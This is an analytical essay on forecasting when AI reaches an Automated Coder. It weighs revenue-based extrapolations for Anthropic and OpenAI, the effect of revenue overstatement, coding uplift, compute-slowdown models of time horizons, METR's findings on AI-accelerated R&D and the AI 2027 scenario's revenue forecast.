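The authors expect revenue growth to slow soon. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but their median estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year while the ECI still rises 15 points a year, the ECI rises about 19 points in the time revenue grows tenfold. The Automated Coder in the example then needs a score of 180 and arrives in 15 months.

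Relating revenue to the ECI, and not simply to time, lets the model account for changes in the pace of AI progress. If data-center construction slows, the ECI score and revenue both rise more slowly, and if AI speeds up AI research, both rise faster.

The revenue level for an Automated Coder is a guess, but the results indicate its rough size. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, found that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and his overall median was November 2027. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Sixteen months of five- to sevenfold annual growth would raise it to between $560 billion and $870 billion, so his guess for the revenue level was probably in that range. Doubling the guess would delay the date by 4.6 months at sixfold annual growth.

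One reply to readers of *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) suggested a less arbitrary marker, the point when AI coding revenue looks set to pass the combined income of all software engineers. To use invented round numbers, 25 million engineers earning an average of $40,000 would make $1 trillion a year. But AI could do all their work without ever bringing in that much revenue, because competing labs would probably charge far less than the engineers' wages.

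The authors acknowledge that the method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as labs giving more of their compute to customers or earning larger margins on it. Even if those stayed constant, revenue might not rise exponentially with the ECI. The authors used their judgment to account for these problems when they chose the growth rate and the revenue level, so a forecaster who lowers the growth rate for the same reasons would correct for them twice.

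### Correcting the revenue method

If revenue grows sixfold per year, correcting a constant 25% overstatement delays the forecast date by ln(1.25) ÷ ln(6) = 0.125 years, or 1.5 months. The corrections to Anthropic's revenue have similarly small effects.

| Correction | Cut in revenue | Delay at sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Partner fees | 8–17% | 0.6–1.2 months |
| Supplier-funded sales, high case | 25% | 1.9 months |
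| Marketplace sales counted as OpenAI counts them | 38% | 3.2 months |

The method compares annualized revenue with a threshold that is also annualized. Switching only the revenue figure to the past year's recognized revenue would wrongly delay the forecast date by almost five months.

If the overstatement has grown over time, it also makes the curve too steep. Suppose reported revenue grew 100-fold over the last 30 ECI points, but the first figure was accurate and the latest is 25% too high. True revenue then grew 80-fold, or tenfold for every 15.8 points. Reaching ten times today's reported revenue would take 17.3 points instead of 15, a delay of just under two months at 15 points a year.

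A wrong growth rate matters much more. A tenfold rise takes about 15 months at sixfold annual growth and about 25 months at threefold growth.

Anthropic's growth since August has been closer to the lower rate. At sixfold growth, its run rate would have risen from $65 billion at the end of July to $102 billion at the end of October, but it reached only $81 billion. After three months, the forecast was 26% above the actual figure. That shortfall equals a delay of about a month and a half, the same delay a 25% overstatement would have caused.

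Three months of data are too few to rule out five- to sevenfold growth, especially since October's growth alone was close to the bottom of that range. But the slowdown is large enough that a forecast should also include lower rates. The next table assumes that an Automated Coder corresponds to $700 billion of annualized revenue, near the middle of the range inferred from Kokotajlo's forecast, and starts from $81 billion at the end of October.

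| Annual growth from October 2026 | Revenue reaches $700 billion | Extra delay if $81 billion is 25% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | January 2028 | 1.5 months |
| Threefold | October 2028 | 2.4 months |
| 2.4-fold, the pace since July | April 2029 | 3.1 months |

The choice of company also affects the growth rate. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026, so a record of the leading developer's revenue has to switch from one company to the other. That record rises from OpenAI's $13 billion in August 2025 to Anthropic's $65 billion a year later, a fivefold increase. Anthropic's own revenue grew much faster, partly because it gained market share.

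### Revenue beside coding speed-up and time horizons

The AI Futures Project gives more weight to coding speed-up, which it calls uplift, than to revenue or time horizons. An uplift of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues report Kokotajlo's median estimates as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this method forecasts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

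The authors prefer uplift to revenue because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Current revenue is known to within perhaps 10%, but nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Current uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in one study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. If uplift were really 1.04 and still doubled every five months, the Automated Coder would arrive 23 months later than his simple calculation gives. No plausible correction to Anthropic's accounts would shift the revenue-based forecast by that much.

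Each author chose how much weight to give the three methods. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the group's website as giving uplift 49.9% of the weight in Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder. That leaves at most about half for revenue, and probably less, because time horizons also count. If the methods give similarly shaped ranges of dates, a 1.5-month error in the revenue date would move his combined median by at most about three weeks, and a 10-month error by at most about five months.

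Kokotajlo took some reassurance from the agreement among the methods because he guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. This is fairly weak support, since one person chose all the inputs with the same general expectations. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

They also disagree with one another by far more than a revenue correction could explain. These were their overall forecasts in August for an Automated Coder, assuming that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible:

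| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Extending revenue to the size of the world economy

Kokotajlo has also extrapolated the growth of AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, reasoning that AI able to do most human work would earn a comparable share of the world's income. He got a date in the "early 2030s". He gave this result some weight, but less than he gave his group's model.

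You and Bye made a similar calculation in August 2026. If AI revenue grew threefold a year from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $105 billion, it would match the current world economy in about six years. They stressed that the calculation was very naive and used it only to show that growth must slow within six years unless AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

With a world economy of about $120 trillion, revenue has to grow about 1,140-fold. The table shows how long that takes at threefold growth, at a slower rate, and at the two labs' actual combined rates for 2025 and for 2026 up to August.

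| Annual growth | Years needed | Year reached | Delay from a 25% overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.2 | 2036 | 3.9 months |
| Threefold | 6.4 | 2033 | 2.4 months |
| 4.7-fold (2025) | 4.5 | 2031 | 1.7 months |
| 7.5-fold (2026 to August) | 3.5 | 2030 | 1.3 months |

Counting Anthropic's marketplace sales the way OpenAI does would lower the combined run rate to about $80 billion and delay the date by three months at threefold growth. The target matters about as much, because AI revenue needs almost four more months to catch up with the world economy if that economy grows 5% a year in dollar terms.

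Matching the world economy is also a questionable threshold. Gross domestic product counts only the value each business adds, while a lab's revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers. AI could also transform the economy long before its revenue was that large. You and Bye note that an industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect. At threefold growth, revenue reaches $10 trillion in late 2030, more than two years before it reaches $120 trillion.

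The largest uncertainty is whether growth stays exponential. You and Bye describe the usual pattern for a maturing company, in which growth falls from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and then to the 20% to 30% typical of large technology companies. If AI revenue spent one year at each of the first three rates and then grew 25% a year, it would reach $945 billion in 2029 but wouldn't match today's world economy until about 2051. A 25% overstatement would then push that date back by exactly one year, because revenue would take a year to grow 25%.

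### When slower compute growth delays capability

Forecasters who start from compute need a rule for how much capability it produces. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive one for the time horizon, which the research group METR measures on software tasks. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute. In the second equation, algorithmic improvement depends on E, the compute used for experiments. The parameter λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

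After enough time, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. The paper then assumes that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute. From 2019 to 2025 both research compute and the time horizon grew at roughly constant rates, and under these assumptions that can happen only if F is a power law. The result is a simple proportion:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

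These are logarithmic growth rates, so halving one means going, for example, from fourfold growth a year to twofold. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate in the past, so c is close to 1.

Whitfill and colleagues test part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with the same algorithms, so the differences in time horizon come mainly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The gains leveled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers consider the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

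They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025, and assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On those projections, compute grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | about 2 years |
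| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | about 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. If the leveling off in the test data is real and continues, the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two. OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times since then, and the paper calls the scenario mainly illustrative, so these delays are more useful for understanding the model than for predicting when the milestones will now be reached.

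In this model, a revenue error affects compute, which in turn affects the time horizon. In the earlier example, where compute tripled each year, a constant 25% overstatement delayed compute by 1.2 months, so it would also delay the time horizon by 1.2 months. The error is larger for a lab with fixed costs and no reserves. In the three cases to 2030, compute grew 19-fold with accurate revenue, 13-fold with overstated revenue, and 10-fold when suppliers also withdrew their funding. With c equal to 1, a lab whose AI could complete ten-hour tasks in 2026 would reach 190, 130 or 100 hours by 2030. A working month is about 167 hours, so the lab would pass that milestone by 2030 only in the first case. In the other two, it would do so about 7 and 12 months later than in the first.

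If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, as it has in the past, the same lab would reach almost 1,200 hours. The ordinary slowdown in compute growth therefore matters far more here than whether revenue was overstated.

An error in compute's growth rate is again more serious than an error in its level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a simple forecast that starts from the 39-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o1 model. With a doubling time of 218 days, one-month tasks are about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If the 39 minutes were 25% too high, the forecast would be 70 days early. But if compute grows threefold a year instead of the expected fourfold, the doubling time lengthens to 275 days under the proportional rule, and the milestone comes 15 months late. A forecaster could make that mistake if an overstatement added a third to reported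 revenue in a single year, and they assumed that compute rises in step with revenue and that the false growth rate would continue.

The weakest assumption is that only compute limits research. The model leaves out human researchers and AI systems that do research, so it can't represent a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself ever faster without needing much more compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and find that halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They estimate that the reduction would be only about 35% if AI assistance tripled the effective research workforce every year.

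Recent evidence suggests this is happening to some extent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. More compute for experiments could still have contributed. But if AI is substituting for researchers this much, a shortage of money for chips would delay progress less than the paper's main model predicts.

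### Is revenue good evidence of capability?

The case for using revenue is that it is harder to game than a benchmark. A lab can train a model to do well on a test, but customers who pay billions of dollars have some reason to check whether the model is useful to them. The size of the world economy also gives revenue a natural upper threshold, whereas it is unclear how long a time horizon an AI needs to replace a programmer.

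In reply to an early version of this argument, Lifland said that revenue projections provide much less evidence than his group's model. Projecting OpenAI's revenue gives a different date from projecting Nvidia's. Growth usually slows as startups become larger, so constant exponential growth is a poor default assumption. Basing the forecast on past companies doesn't help, because none has grown to the size of the world economy, and their history would imply that AI never will. To decide when growth will slow, a forecaster has to consider what future AI will be able to do, which is what the revenue projection was meant to predict.

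Another participant in that discussion suggested using revenue as a warning sign instead. Most companies find one successful product and then slow down. If labs keep more than doubling their revenue each year even at $100 billion, they are probably releasing one increasingly useful product after another. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue has now passed $100 billion and is still more than doubling each year. This is evidence that AI is becoming more useful, though it doesn't give a date.

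The August method partly answers Lifland's objection by relating revenue to capability, so a forecast can include the reasons capability might speed up or slow down. The method still works only if the past relation between revenue and capability continues. Wider adoption also raised revenue while the models were improving, and fitting a curve to that period means attributing all the growth to better models.

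Readers of the August update raised the same problem. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog trusted the revenue method least, because much of 2026's AI revenue came from companies' pilot projects and "vendor-financed compute commitments". The objection about vendor financing applies mostly to suppliers' revenue, which the method leaves out. Pilot projects are a better reason for doubt, because a customer can try a product and then drop it. Another reader noted that competition could hold revenue down while capability kept rising, so the method can also give dates that are too late.

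Measurements of AI's work inside companies are another check on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. The length of tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. His evidence supports the complaint about benchmarks, but it doesn't show that revenue is a good substitute. OpenAI's revenue grew quickly over roughly the same months, so revenue and performance on real tasks can diverge too.

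Revenue also doesn't reflect the models a lab hasn't released, because customers can't pay for them yet. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's recent acceleration came from internal models that finished training between July and October. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, just as progress inside the company sped up, according to METR. If METR is right, a forecaster who relied on revenue alone would have moved the forecast date in the wrong direction.

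METR's findings changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts far more than any revenue correction would. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update defines that arrival roughly as the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

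The evidence for that change is harder for outsiders to check than Anthropic's revenue. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". A forecaster can reasonably give METR's findings more weight than Anthropic's revenue because they are closer to what forecasters want to know, but should keep a wide range of dates until more of the data is public.

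### AI 2027's revenue forecast

Discounting a revenue figure can cause errors as large as accepting an inflated one. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, forecast $140 billion in revenue for its leading company in 2027, which one critic called implausible. A forecaster who agreed and halved the figure would have expected $70 billion in 2027, but Anthropic's run rate reached $71 billion on September 30, 2026. At the threefold annual growth in the scenario's compute forecast, halving the figure would have delayed every revenue threshold by almost eight months.

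Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and OpenAI's was approaching $50 billion a month earlier. If the $140 billion means revenue booked during 2027, Anthropic's run rate must reach about that level by the middle of the year, which requires it to grow about 2.2-fold a year. If it means the run rate at the end of 2027, growth of 60% a year is enough. Anthropic's run rate has been growing at an annual rate of 2.4-fold since July, so the forecast now looks achievable on either reading, though the first leaves little room for a further slowdown. Deducting partner fees at the high estimate of 17% would raise the growth required on the first reading to about 2.8-fold a year.

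The revenue forecast could prove right even if the scenario's dates are wrong. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%, and by August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. In the scenario, an Automated Coder arrives around the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in mid-2027. A forecaster who saw revenue on course and assumed everything else was too would have expected the Automated Coder about seven months earlier than those broader measures implied.
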